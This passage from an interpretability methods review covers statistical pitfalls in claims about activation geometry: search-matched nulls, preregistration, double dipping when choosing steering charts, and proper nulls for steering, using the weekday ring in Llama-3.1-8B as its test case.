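One can compare layers fairly within a single network by ranking each layer's score among its own shuffles and then taking the best rank, in both the real and shuffled searches. This does not necessarily make comparisons between networks fair. When Shi and colleagues corrected each pair of layers before taking the maximum, the correlation with size was still −0.88.

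Some searches are hard to repeat on null data. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,500 groups by eye, which is too much work to repeat 999 times. An easier check is to hide the real plot among 19 plots of shuffled data and ask someone who has not seen it to pick the odd one out. A random guess would be right one time in 20. For an adaptive search like Kendiukhov's 141 hypotheses, a fair comparison would mean running the same AI agent on null data from the start.

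### Labels from outside the activations

The search-matched null assumes that the researcher can list the label schemes under consideration. This is easy for weekdays, because the calendar fixes their names and order regardless of the plot. It is much harder if the researcher finds seven groups of activations around a ring, reads the texts in each group, and then thinks of names for the groups and a reason for their order.

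A researcher who looks for a labelling scheme after seeing the order of the groups can easily find one that fits by chance. Suppose the order is random and the researcher considers 20 unrelated schemes, such as alphabetical order, word length, frequency and mood. Each scheme has a 1/360 probability of matching the order exactly, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 5.4%. If the researcher also accepts a match with one pair of neighbours swapped, which is tempting when the rest fits, the chance rises to 36%. A shuffle test on the winning scheme will not reveal this problem, because it does not account for the other 19.

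Researchers often have a language model name the elements of a sparse autoencoder and then judge whether marked tokens fit the names, as Heap and colleagues did. A good score on this check can be weak evidence that a name is right. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored checks of GPT-2 elements on Neuronpedia, a public website. The models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and wrong examples) was 83.8%. A rule that only counted the marks, ignoring both the name and the text, reached 96.9%. It could do this because the software had put more marks on the wrong examples, 3.6 on average against 1.9, and the rule was given the number of marks a wrong example gets.

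Labels are safest when they come from a source that existed before the analysis, such as a calendar, a map or a dictionary. When no such source exists, as for shades of emotion, people can sort or rate the texts without seeing the activations. The researcher also has to settle details in advance, such as whether to keep "May", drop it or use only sentences in which it clearly means the month, since a ring of twelve months depends on that choice.

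David and Fomin chose the scrambled weekday orders themselves, so the experiment set the labels. To check that they were not merely renaming the points of a fixed arrangement, they also took prompts with identical tokens under the natural and scrambled orders, and compared the activations from each prompt with both orders. The activations matched the order in their own prompt.

### What a preregistration contains

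Preregistration extends the same idea from labels to the whole analysis, including the rule for reaching a verdict. The researcher makes a dated record of all this before seeing any results. Medical researchers adopted the practice for clinical trials, and psychologists took it up in the 2010s after several well-known findings failed to replicate.

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed preregistration for language technology in *Preregistering NLP Research*, when the field rarely discussed it. They drew up preregistration questions for different kinds of study and argued for registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before there are results. Hofman and colleagues (2023) made a similar case for machine learning in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. Researchers who build predictive models often make decisions after looking at the data and reuse test data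 without meaning to. Hofman and colleagues offered a short template for a plan and tried it out with machine-learning researchers.

A useful plan is specific enough that two people who follow it will report the same verdict. For a claim about the shape of activations, it should settle

- the model, the prompts, the token position and the labels, with any exclusions
- the layers and components to search, and a null that repeats the search
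- the statistic, the number of shuffles and the smallest effect that would matter
- which results would support the claim, which would count against it, and which would decide nothing.

People tend to neglect the last item. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompting methods, the plan specified that the result would be "premise not met" if the premise itself failed. It also listed conclusions that would not be drawn unless the data supported them. Before the main run, Mahale drafted two abstracts, one for each outcome, and opened an append-only file for deviations from the plan. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of published claims about compressed models, fixed its rules for including claims before calculating any claim's statistical power, so nobody could select the claims that would make the best headline.

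### A prediction that came out backwards

The most thorough preregistered study of activation geometry so far is *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026). It tested the prediction that activation space is most curved along directions that carry meaning. If that were true, researchers could use curvature to find where a network represents concepts.

Javidnia measured holonomy around loops of clusters. Holonomy is the angle by which a direction turns when it is carried around a closed path without being twisted. The angle is zero on a flat sheet of paper, but on a globe, an arrow carried this way from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole returns turned by 90°. Dividing the angle by the area inside the loop gives a measure of curvature.

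Richards took one activation from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B for each of 390 Wikipedia passages and drew tiny loops in three kinds of plane.

- An active-feature plane contains the directions of two autoencoder elements that are both active on that passage, chosen for their joint strength.
- A mixed-feature plane combines one active element with a randomly chosen inactive one.
- A random plane contains two random directions.

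The measurement depends on what the next layer does with the activation. Let *D* hold the plane's two directions as columns, and let *J* be the Jacobian, a table of how small changes to the activation affect the output of the next layer. Each step along the loop, from point *i* to point *i* + 1, multiplies the frame by (*J*(*i*+1)*D*)⁺*J*(*i*)*D*, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square. The product of all the steps is a two-by-two matrix *T*, which would be the identity if nothing had changed. The holonomy is then

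*H* = ½|*T*₂₁ − *T*₁₂| / area

with the area also measured by its effect on the next layer.

Active-feature planes usually contain a larger part of the activation than random planes do, which alone might affect the result. Richards therefore shifted the loops so that the part within the plane had one of two fixed lengths. Three kinds of plane, two lengths and 390 points give 2,340 measurements. The plan set the smallest effect of interest at a 25% increase in holonomy (log 1.25 = 0.223) and allowed four verdicts.

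| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Corroborated | The whole 95% interval lies above 0.223 |
| Falsified | The whole interval lies below 0.223 |
| Inconclusive | The interval includes 0.223 |
| Undefined | The data do not permit a fair comparison |

Active-feature planes had less holonomy than mixed-feature planes, so under the plan, the prediction that they would have more was falsified. The difference in natural logarithms was −0.294 (95% interval −0.440 to −0.149), or about 25% less holonomy (14% to 36%). The difference had the same sign at both lengths and barely changed when Richards adjusted for two other properties of the planes.

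The verdict would also have been "falsified" if the effect had been zero, so it does not by itself show a reversal. A second hypothesis, that loops have more holonomy where the part of the activation in the plane is longer, also counts as falsified, although its interval (−0.227 to 0.039) includes zero. The main result is good evidence of a decrease, but the plan had no verdict for one. If the plan's threshold were mirrored, so that the whole interval had to be below −0.223, the main result would be inconclusive, because its interval extends up to −0.149.

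The rule also made the predicted increase hard to corroborate. Richards chose the number of points to give a 90% chance of distinguishing a 25% increase from zero, but a verdict of "corroborated" required the whole interval to lie above 25%. With an interval as wide as the one obtained, a 90% chance of that verdict would have required a true increase of nearly 60%. Anyone writing such a plan should calculate power for the verdict itself.

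A third hypothesis, that holonomy rises from random to mixed to active planes, remained undefined because the part of the activation in random planes was so much smaller that no common lengths existed for all three kinds. The plan included a fallback for this case, a comparison of just the two kinds that use autoencoder elements. Richards revised the plan once, before any experimental data existed, because the variance used for planning came from the wrong place in the layer. The correction used only points set aside for pilot work.

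Several possible explanations for the reversal were noticed, or properly considered, only after the freeze. An active-feature plane uses the strongest pair of elements, so it differs from the mixed plane in strength as well as in the number of active elements, and the mixed plane is half meaningful. Fixing the lengths also moved the loops away from real activations, typically by 11 loop radii for active planes and 14 for mixed ones, but this difference explained less than 1% of the variation in the result. Stretching and shearing of the frame were a more serious concern, because the overall change in the frame explained 40% of the variation, though some of that link is presumably automatic if the overall change includes the turn. One planned safeguard could not work because it required the covariance of 390 activations in 2,304 dimensions, which leaves most directions with no measured variance,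 so Richards used distances to near neighbours instead.

The plan could not prevent any of these problems, some of which follow from arithmetic that one can do in advance. But it did stop Richards from claiming that the theory had implied the decrease all along. Richards could easily have done so by writing that networks use meaningful directions more smoothly.

### Failed predictions and amended plans

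A plan is of little use if the paper reports only the predictions that came true. Shi and colleagues list every preregistered prediction with its outcome and print the failures in bold. For example, they predicted that correcting the maximum over layers would lower the correlation between size and similarity by at least 0.10 in the Pythia models, as it had in another family, but the correlation fell by only 0.034. The plan made three further tests conditional on this one, so they did not run those as confirmatory tests. Another rule returned the verdict "genuine global loss". They say that wording is false, because the trend had not disappeared. They have published all of their plans except ten files, so outsiders cannot yet check everything.

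*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) keeps a similar ledger, with a third column for predictions that cannot be scored because a validity check failed. These predictions never count as passes or failures.

Plans also change. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied what chat models respond to when they refuse a request, and committed a dated amendment to a public repository before each recalculation that departed from the original plan. One amendment concerned a check that partly failed. Reblitz-Richardson had to recompute four principal components that an earlier session had not saved. The first, second and fourth matched their old values, but the third did not (0.157 instead of 0.018). The space spanned by all four matched within the permitted 0.05, and the analysis went ahead under an amended rule based only on that space.

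This makes mathematical sense because when two components have almost the same variance, PCA may return any rotation of them, and only the plane they span is stable. But an amendment written after the first results is still made with knowledge of the data, even if it precedes the next calculation. Readers can use the date to see which choices to examine more closely. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language models' mathematics, the researchers withdrew one pass mark for a Gemma model on the day they froze the plan, before measuring anything. They then gave no verdict on that item, which is easier to defend than setting a new pass mark.

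### Objections to preregistration

Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring by looking through thousands of plots, and nobody could have preregistered it. Researchers in this field still know little about their subject, so they need to be free to explore. Preregistration does not forbid exploration, but it may lead journals and readers to treat exploratory work as second-rate.

It is also hard to verify that a plan came before the results. A clinical trial takes years, and researchers register it before its data exist. But anyone can download Gemma 2 2B, run most of an analysis in an afternoon, and write the plan in the evening. The records that some studies offer would not expose this. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* acknowledges that only a private repository records when the plan was frozen. The paper gives the plan's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone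 alters the file. Readers can use it to check that a copy of the plan is genuine, but not when the plan was written. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" likewise means a local file with a time stamp and a hash, not an entry in an outside registry. And Git, which many projects use to track versions, lets users give a commit any date.

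Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a statistical test is informative only if it follows from the theory in question, and that writing the test down early does nothing to strengthen that connection. Researchers can preregister bad theories, methods and analyses. Szollosi and colleagues also saw little reason to expect that filling in a plan would lead researchers to better theories.

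In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds in advance for the claim that a specification explains a small transformer trained on bracket sequences. McCann then built the specification from the trained network's own weights, so it met the threshold for weight differences by construction. A mathematical identity guaranteed that it would meet two more. Only the comparison of outputs could fail, and it did, at 1.74 times the permitted error. McCann discloses all this. The same thresholds were more useful on independently trained copies of the network, where predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.52 to 0.69 instead of the required 0.99. While trying to explain this failure, McCann found that the copies compute the same function in rotated coordinates.

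Mahale's registered test compared real circuits with random ones, pooling all sizes, and the real circuits were less consistent. This result was misleading because large random circuits touch every part of the network and so all give the same statement. At equal sizes, the real circuits were more consistent.

Preregistered follow-ups answer the objection about exploration. Chen noticed after the fact that a rule that looks for the largest number of marks in each run can beat the language-model scorers without knowing how many marks a wrong example gets. The rule scored 90.5% on the GPT-2 data that had suggested it. Chen then froze it, preregistered a test on 500 new elements, and got 90.2%, against 84.4% for the language models. The second test was needed to show that the exploratory figure was hardly inflated. A researcher who finds a ring by browsing can likewise preregister a test on a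 new concept or a new model.

Untouched models help with verification too. *Natural Ungrokking* set aside three random seeds before training networks with them, and has left those networks unexamined for a later test. Shi and colleagues fixed their predictions for Pythia before downloading any of its weights. In both cases readers have to take the researchers' word, since nobody can prove that they did not look. A plan publicly registered before a model's release is much stronger evidence, at least if the plan's author does not work for the developer. New open models appear often enough to make this practical, but they learn from much the same text as the old ones. A ring that comes from word counts will therefore appear in them as well, and repeating the result will not show that the ring reflects anything beyond those counts.

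Time stamps and tests on new models don't answer Szollosi and colleagues' objection, because a bad test can still be registered publicly and on time, and give reproducible results. Registered reports help somewhat, since reviewers can object to a test while researchers can still change it. Researchers can also check a plan by running all of it on artificial data, once with a ring and once without. For example, a trial run on seven equally distant averages would show that the sample-level shuffle is a poor test of a weekday circle before anyone looked at real activations.

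## Choosing a chart on one set of data and steering on another

A complete, publicly registered plan can still contain a circular test. Suppose a researcher fits a ring of weekdays in every layer, keeps the layer where moving activations around the ring changes the model's answers most, and then cites those changed answers as evidence that the model uses the ring. The researcher chose the layer because of those answers, so they barely test the claim. Using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it is called double dipping, a term that Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues popularized in a 2009 neuroscience article. In a typical case, a researcher picks the brain regions that respond most strongly to a stimulus, then reports the strength of their response from the same scans.

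Double dipping can also happen before any steering. *The Granularity Axis* builds its direction by subtracting the average activation for the two lowest levels of social role from the average for the two highest. The same roles then line up along the direction, with a rank correlation of 0.95 in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. As noted earlier, this order is less remarkable when the direction is rebuilt for each shuffle. About one shuffle in eight then did at least as well in Qwen, and about one in 14 in Llama (*p* = 0.13 and 0.07). Roles left out when building the direction provide better evidence. Their rank correlation was still 0.93 in both models, whereas a direction built from arbitrary groups should put new roles in no particular order.

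### The best of 20 useless charts

Suppose a researcher has 20 charts, one for each combination of five layers and four subspaces, and none of them affects the model. The researcher steers with each chart on 100 prompts and scores it by the average rise in the probability of the target day. Every chart's true score is zero, so any differences between the measured scores are noise, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 percentage points.

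If the errors are independent and normal, the highest of the 20 scores averages

∫ *x* × 20 φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)¹⁹ d*x* = 1.87 standard errors,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The best useless chart therefore appears to raise the probability by 3.7 points. Someone who saw only this chart would calculate a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. With five charts the expected best is 2.3 points, and with 100 it is 5.0.

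Using 400 prompts would halve the standard error and lower the expected best to 1.9 points, but this is still 1.87 standard errors, so the p-value would be just as misleading. Charts from neighbouring layers also tend to make the same errors, which lowers the expected best a little. If the errors of any two charts correlate at 0.5, the expected best of the 20 is 2.6 points with the original number of prompts.

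On new prompts, the winner's expected score is zero again. If the charts do differ, with true effects that vary by 1 point around zero, the winner scores 4.2 points on average in the search and 0.8 on new prompts. The winner is then better than the average chart, but its search score overstates its effect about fivefold.

### Three sets of prompts

Testing on new prompts corrects an inflated score, but it is not enough to support a claim about shape. Such a claim means that the network uses an arrangement visible in its activations. If that is true, a chart chosen only for how well it describes the activations should also steer the model. If the researcher chooses the chart because it steers, successful steering no longer tests this prediction, and the chart may have little to do with the arrangement. The following procedure separates the choice of chart from the steering test.

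1. Divide the prompts into three sets before computing anything. Keep related prompts together, such as the seven versions of one sentence template, so that no wording appears in two sets.
2. Fit all the candidate charts on the first set, covering every layer, subspace and type of curve under consideration.
3. Choose one chart on the second set by a criterion that involves no steering, such as how well it predicts the position of a day left out of the fitting.
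4. Freeze the chart, the token position, the size of the push, the outcome measure, the nulls and the rule for a verdict.
5. Steer on the third set, once, with the chart and with the nulls.

If the chart fails, a second candidate needs new prompts. The size of the push is harder to choose, because tuning it requires steering. The researcher can fix the size in advance, or avoid choosing one by setting the coordinate to its value in another prompt. If tuning is unavoidable, it needs a separate set of prompts, and the nulls should be tuned the same way.

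Splitting the data makes each set small. Twenty templates with seven days each might give 56 prompts for fitting, 28 for choosing and 56 for steering. A steering success rate near 50% would then have a standard error of about 7 points, even if the prompts were independent.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses a similar procedure to study whether a model that explains its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh chose a layer by how accurately its activations revealed which option the expert had named, not by the effect of steering. To use the limited data fully, Eftekharizadeh divided the test items into five parts and steered each part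 with directions fitted on the other four.

Eftekharizadeh measured how far steering moved the first word of the explanation towards what the model would have written if the expert had named a different wrong option. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the fitted direction gave 0.18% of the full change on the selection set (95% interval 0.03% to 0.35%) and −0.06% on the test set (−0.13% to 0.01%). Eftekharizadeh had not searched the layers for the one where this effect was largest. But the selection-set result was one of several, and a researcher who did not check it on the test set could have published it.

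Choosing without steering can also lead to the wrong layer. In two of the models, the option was easiest to read from layers 2 and 3, which are close to the words of the prompt, but the network may use the information elsewhere. A failed test at such a layer therefore leaves the claim unproven but doesn't refute it.

### A held-out level and independent raters

*The Granularity Axis* separates some of these stages. Its 75 roles span five levels, from individuals, such as a worried parent, through community groups, organisations and national institutions to figures such as the president of the World Bank. The researchers built the direction without the middle level, which still fell between the others. In Qwen3-8B the five levels averaged 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3 along the direction. The middle level's position remained significant when the researchers rebuilt the direction for each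 shuffle (*p* = 0.02 in Qwen and 0.005 in Llama), but the small gap between the top two levels did not.

The researchers had assigned the levels with help from a language model, so they later asked five people to sort the roles from descriptions alone. The raters agreed closely, and their typical rating matched the original level for 66 of the 75 roles. The other nine moved up by one level, which did not change the order of the levels along the direction.

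The steering test used questions that had not been used to build the direction, and a separate language model rated each answer from 1 (personal) to 5 (institutional). On 12 questions about individual problems, pushing towards the institutional end raised Llama's average from 2.00 to 3.17. Qwen's rose only from 2.17 to 2.67, and the whole increase came from five of the 12 questions. On 40 questions about public policy, pushing towards the personal end lowered Llama's average from 4.53 to 3.13, but 42.5% of the answers became repetitive or incoherent. Qwen's average barely changed, from 4.90 to 4.82.

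The effects on behaviour were thus much less consistent than the order of the roles, which was nearly the same in the two models. The effects could also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several steering layers without stating which score they used to choose one, and they kept no record of rejected candidates for the 12 questions.

### Choosing a chart because it steers

A researcher who only wants to steer a model can choose the chart that steers best, provided that they measure its success again on new data. Someone who wants a model to write more concisely, for example, needs a vector that works, whatever shape it belongs to.

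Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared places in a text from which to read the activations for a steering vector, such as the last token of an instruction or the whole of an example answer. For their main scores, they took the best result over a grid of layers and steering strengths. They acknowledge that this may overstate what a user would get with settings fixed beforehand. As a check, they chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, over five random splits. The table shows how much more often steering succeeded with vectors from the last token of the instruction than with vectors averaged over an example answer.

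| Model | Best settings on the same questions | Settings chosen on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.217 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.287 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.305 | 0.281 |

The advantage shrank by less than a tenth. Both kinds of vector had benefited from the same search, so most of the inflation should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but each score alone would still be inflated.

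Choosing by steering success can mislead us about what a direction represents, even when the final test uses new prompts. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, used a dataset in which the same behaviour is taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. They grouped situations with the same setting and behaviour and kept each group within a single set, with 10,620 groups for training, 1,328 for validation and 1,302 for testing. They confirmed that no situation appeared in two sets, and fixed the layer and the strength before testing.

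The steering vectors came from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Gao and colleagues kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which label. If a vector represents "expected", it should now favour the new letter for "expected", but if it merely pushes the model towards "C", it should go on favouring C. The table gives averages over four models at four depths, measured by how much steering widens the gap in probability between the target option and the opposite one. (The last column follows from their figures by subtraction.)

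| Depth in the network | Original letters | Reassigned letters: effect on the old letter | Reassigned letters: effect on the right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.238 | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.241 | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.305 | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.171 | 0.160 | −0.048 |

A researcher who chose the depth where steering worked best with the original letters would pick 75%, where the vectors control the letter rather than the meaning. Testing on new prompts with the same letters would confirm that choice. At 50% depth, the gain with the original letters is smaller, but more of it comes from controlling the meaning.

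Gao and colleagues had fixed the 75% depth in advance for their main experiments, so clean data and a blind choice of layer did not prevent the problem. All three sets shared the same letters, and only changing the letters exposed the problem. The steering set should therefore also vary something that should not matter if the claim is true, such as the answer format or the language of the prompt. On another dataset, of social norms, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter, so the problem is not universal.

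### Nulls for steering

A large enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output. Showing that a chart matters therefore requires comparing steering along it with pushes that lack the claimed content. The choice of comparison determines what a successful result shows.

| Null | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | The length of the vector | Would any vector of this length do the same? |
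| Covariance-matched direction | The length, and the directions in which activations tend to vary | Would any typical variation do the same? |
| Vector refitted on shuffled labels | The length, the training activations and the fitting method | Do the labels matter, or would the method find an effective vector without them? |

Random directions are a weak null for steering. If the later layers respond to only 64 of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/64 of its squared length in those dimensions, so its component there is only about an eighth of its full length. In the interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan found that random directions changed GPT-2's output far less than directions with the covariance of real activations. The report also found that moving towards another real activation had a larger effect than moving in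 a covariance-matched direction. Stefan later lost confidence in this second result because a better baseline might explain much of the difference, so a covariance-matched null can also be too easy to beat.

Eftekharizadeh compared the fitted directions with covariance-matched vectors and with vectors refitted after randomly relabelling the options in each training item. The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the fitted direction gave 0.28% of the full change. This was larger than the effect of erasing the covariance-matched vectors in all three runs. But the vectors from shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, which failed the rule fixed in advance that the upper end of the confidence interval for this share be below 50%. With only the covariance-matched control, the effect would have looked specific to the options.

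The shuffled vectors are a severe test because each is a weighted sum of the same activation differences that the real vector comes from. About 95% of the squared size of those differences depends on which options the expert named, so roughly 95% of a shuffled vector's squared length should also lie in the few dimensions that separate the options. Erasing a shuffled vector therefore probably removes some information about the expert's choice too. Failing this test wouldn't show that the model ignores that information, because the null tests only whether it matters which two options a vector was fitted to. To test whether the model uses any information about the expert's choice, one could refit the vector on pairs of prompts that name the same option and differ only in wording.

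Vectors of equal length can also change an activation by different amounts. Erasing a direction *v* of length 1 from an activation *h* removes a piece of size |*h* · *v*|, which is small if the activation has little of that direction in it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled vectors typically removed pieces 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the real vector did, which makes that comparison fair. Another intervention, in Llama-3.2-1B, replaced the activation's component along the direction with the component from a prompt naming the other option. It passed every preset test, but the real vector changed the activations about three times as much as the shuffled vectors and twelve times as much as the covariance-matched ones, so the size of the change could explain the success.

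A curve through labelled averages needs a different null, because shuffling the labels of individual weekday prompts tests only whether the days differ, with or without steering. To test the ring, the researcher can keep each day's average in place and join the seven averages in one of the other 359 circular orders. Steering to a day's own position gives the same activation in every order, so only the outputs at positions between days can provide evidence for the calendar order.

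### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Some methods learn the chart from the results of steering. In distributed alignment search, the researcher starts with an algorithm the network might be using, such as one that stores the starting day and then adds a number. A trainable map turns each activation into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the starting day. The researcher swaps the starting-day coordinates between two prompts, converts the result back into an activation and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map until the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the swap.

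The map is usually linear. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if it can be any non-linear function, then under certain assumptions it can match any algorithm to any network, even one with random weights. This is possible because the map itself can compute the algorithm's answer. Suppose a random network gives every prompt a different activation, and for each day, some activations make it output that day. When a swap changes the starting day, a flexible enough map can compute the new answer and return an activation that produces it. The steering succeeds on every such prompt, although the network has never learned anything about days.

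Testing on held-out prompts can reveal that a map has memorised its training prompts, but not that it has learned the calendar. A better check is to train an equally flexible map on a network with random weights. If steering also succeeds there, its success in the trained network is no evidence that the trained network uses the algorithm. Restricting the map to linear functions helps, but a linear map from thousands of dimensions can still fit many arrangements, as the heptagon with arbitrarily placed days showed.

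### Activations that no input produces

Steering can also succeed through a mechanism that the network never uses on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined three common types of intervention and found that all of them moved activations away from where real inputs put them. This can happen even when an intervention only combines values from real activations. Suppose activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

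Grant and colleagues show in a small network why this matters. An activation has four numbers, and the network assigns it to class A if any of three units is active:

- the first computes 0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ + 0.5*x*₄ − 0.5
- the second computes *x*₂ − 0.5
- the third computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₃ − *x*₄

with negative results set to zero. Real inputs produce only four activations. Class A has (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates the first unit, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates the second. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none. The third unit is silent for all four.

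The usual steering vector is the average for A minus the average for B, or (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A. But only the third unit is active, and it plays no part in how the network recognises real members of A, so the successful steering doesn't show how the network normally works. In an extended version of the example, the same steered activation gives A in some contexts and a third class in others, so a test in one context can miss the side effect.

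The average of class A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates none of the units, so the network doesn't assign it to A. Charts often pass through class averages, and an average can be an activation that no input produces.

Steering activations outside their natural range does no harm if later layers ignore the difference, or if the only goal is to control the output. Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell harmless cases from harmful ones, but in an artificial task they reduced the problem by training the map to keep steered activations close to real ones with the intended values. This cut a measure of the distance between steered and real activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without the training.

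A researcher can at least measure how far steered activations lie from their nearest real neighbours and compare this with the usual distance between real activations. The researcher can also move each steered activation to the nearest mixture of real activations from the target class and run the network again. In the small example, this changes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network no longer outputs A.

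## The weekday ring as a test case

By late 2026, three groups had steered or patched activations for the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B and got results that seem to conflict. Wurgaft and colleagues got smooth transitions from day to day, Gupta and colleagues got sudden steps, and Feucht and colleagues found that the model does calendar arithmetic without using the ring. The controls from earlier sections explain most of the disagreement.

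### Two curves that would agree anyway

Wurgaft and colleagues asked the model 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token after layer 28 of 32, shortly before the model answers. Besides the spline through the seven average activations, they fitted one through the seven average outputs. An output here is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. They measured the distance between two outputs *p* and *q* by the Hellinger distance,

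*d* = √(1 − Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ))

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no overlap. The average outputs also formed a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to its neighbours.

Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves have nearly the same shape, apart from scale.

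Days with no order could give the same result. If the seven averages are equally far apart in both spaces and joined in the same order, all seven arcs of each curve have the same length. The distance between two days along either curve is then proportional to the number of steps between them, so the correlation is exactly 1.

Real averages are never exactly equidistant, so let the arc lengths vary at random, independently in the two spaces, with a relative standard deviation of *v*. Of the 21 pairs of days, seven are one step apart, seven are two and seven are three. With arcs of average length 1, the number of steps contributes a variance of 2/3 to the distances, and the unequal arcs add about 4*v*²/3. Only the part from the number of steps is common to both spaces, so

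*r* ≈ (2/3) / (2/3 + 4*v*²/3) = 1/(1 + 2*v*²).

If the arcs vary by 10%, the correlation is 0.98, and at 20% it is still 0.93. Distances between random points in 64 dimensions, the number Wurgaft and colleagues kept, vary by about 9%. So two unrelated sets of seven such points, joined in the same order, would correlate at about 0.98.

The outputs have only eight dimensions, but they are nearly equidistant when the model is confident. Suppose the model gives the right day 90%, each neighbouring day 4% and each of the other four days 0.5%. The distances between outputs for days one, two and three steps apart are then 0.76, 0.89 and 0.90. In a regular heptagon, days three steps apart are 2.25 times as far from each other as neighbouring days are, but here the ratio is only 1.18.

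The lower correlations for straight-line distances are poor evidence for a ring, because the gap between the two kinds of correlation widens as the ring disappears. In a flat, regular heptagon, the straight-line distances between days correlate with distances around the ring at 0.99. If the days are equidistant, their straight-line distances are all the same and cannot correlate with anything.

The paper's appendices contain no comparison with random points or with days joined in a scrambled order. A fair test would leave out the curves and correlate the 21 straight-line distances between average activations with the 21 between average outputs. It would then relabel the days in one of the spaces in all 5,040 ways and see where the real correlation ranks. Another test could keep the curves but rejoin the days, in both spaces, in each of the 360 circular orders. If most orders give a correlation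 near 0.99, that figure is not evidence for calendar order.

In another experiment from the same paper, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car on a hill. They computed its "output" distribution over positions from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position. The distances again correlated at 0.99, but this agreement was partly built in because the curve through the outputs is a function of the activations.

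### Smooth transitions at layer 28

The steering experiments are a better test because they could have failed even with well-fitted curves. For each pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to the other's in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. When they followed the curve from Tuesday to Friday, probability passed steadily through Wednesday and Thursday. When they followed a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and at times unrelated tokens together became more likely than any single day.

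To measure this, they took the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ√(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ), between each output and the nearest point on the output curve, and summed it along each path. The totals for the curved and straight paths were 0.34 and 0.93 respectively for weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months. Across all four concepts, the total was on average 2.8 times lower for the curved path.

Part of this advantage arises because the curve from Tuesday to Friday was built to pass through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, where the model's outputs are naturally close to its usual answers for those days. The straight line misses both averages. A curve that joined the days in any other order would share this part of the advantage, but the study has no such curve for comparison.

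The two methods also changed different amounts of the activation. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components of the prompt's activation, whereas straight-line steering replaced all 4,096 numbers. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the path with the effect of how much of the activation was replaced. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* repeated the tasks with the same 64-component rule for lines and splines, but its own method replaces the whole activation, which creates the reverse problem. The paper acknowledges that this accounts for part of the method's success in reaching the target day.

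That method is not given the order of the days or the fact that they form a loop. It learns a measure of distance between activations from the distances between the model's outputs, then searches for the shortest path. On the same naturalness measure, it did 12 times better than the baselines for weekdays and 2.4 times better for months, but worse for letters and ages. Even allowing for the unequal replacement, natural transitions between weekdays evidently don't require fitting a closed curve in advance.

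Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them, starting from a straight line. The path they found bent towards the activation curve. On a scale where 1 means lying exactly on the curve, the path scored 0.77 for weekdays and the straight line scored 0.42. For months, the scores were 0.75 and 0.32.

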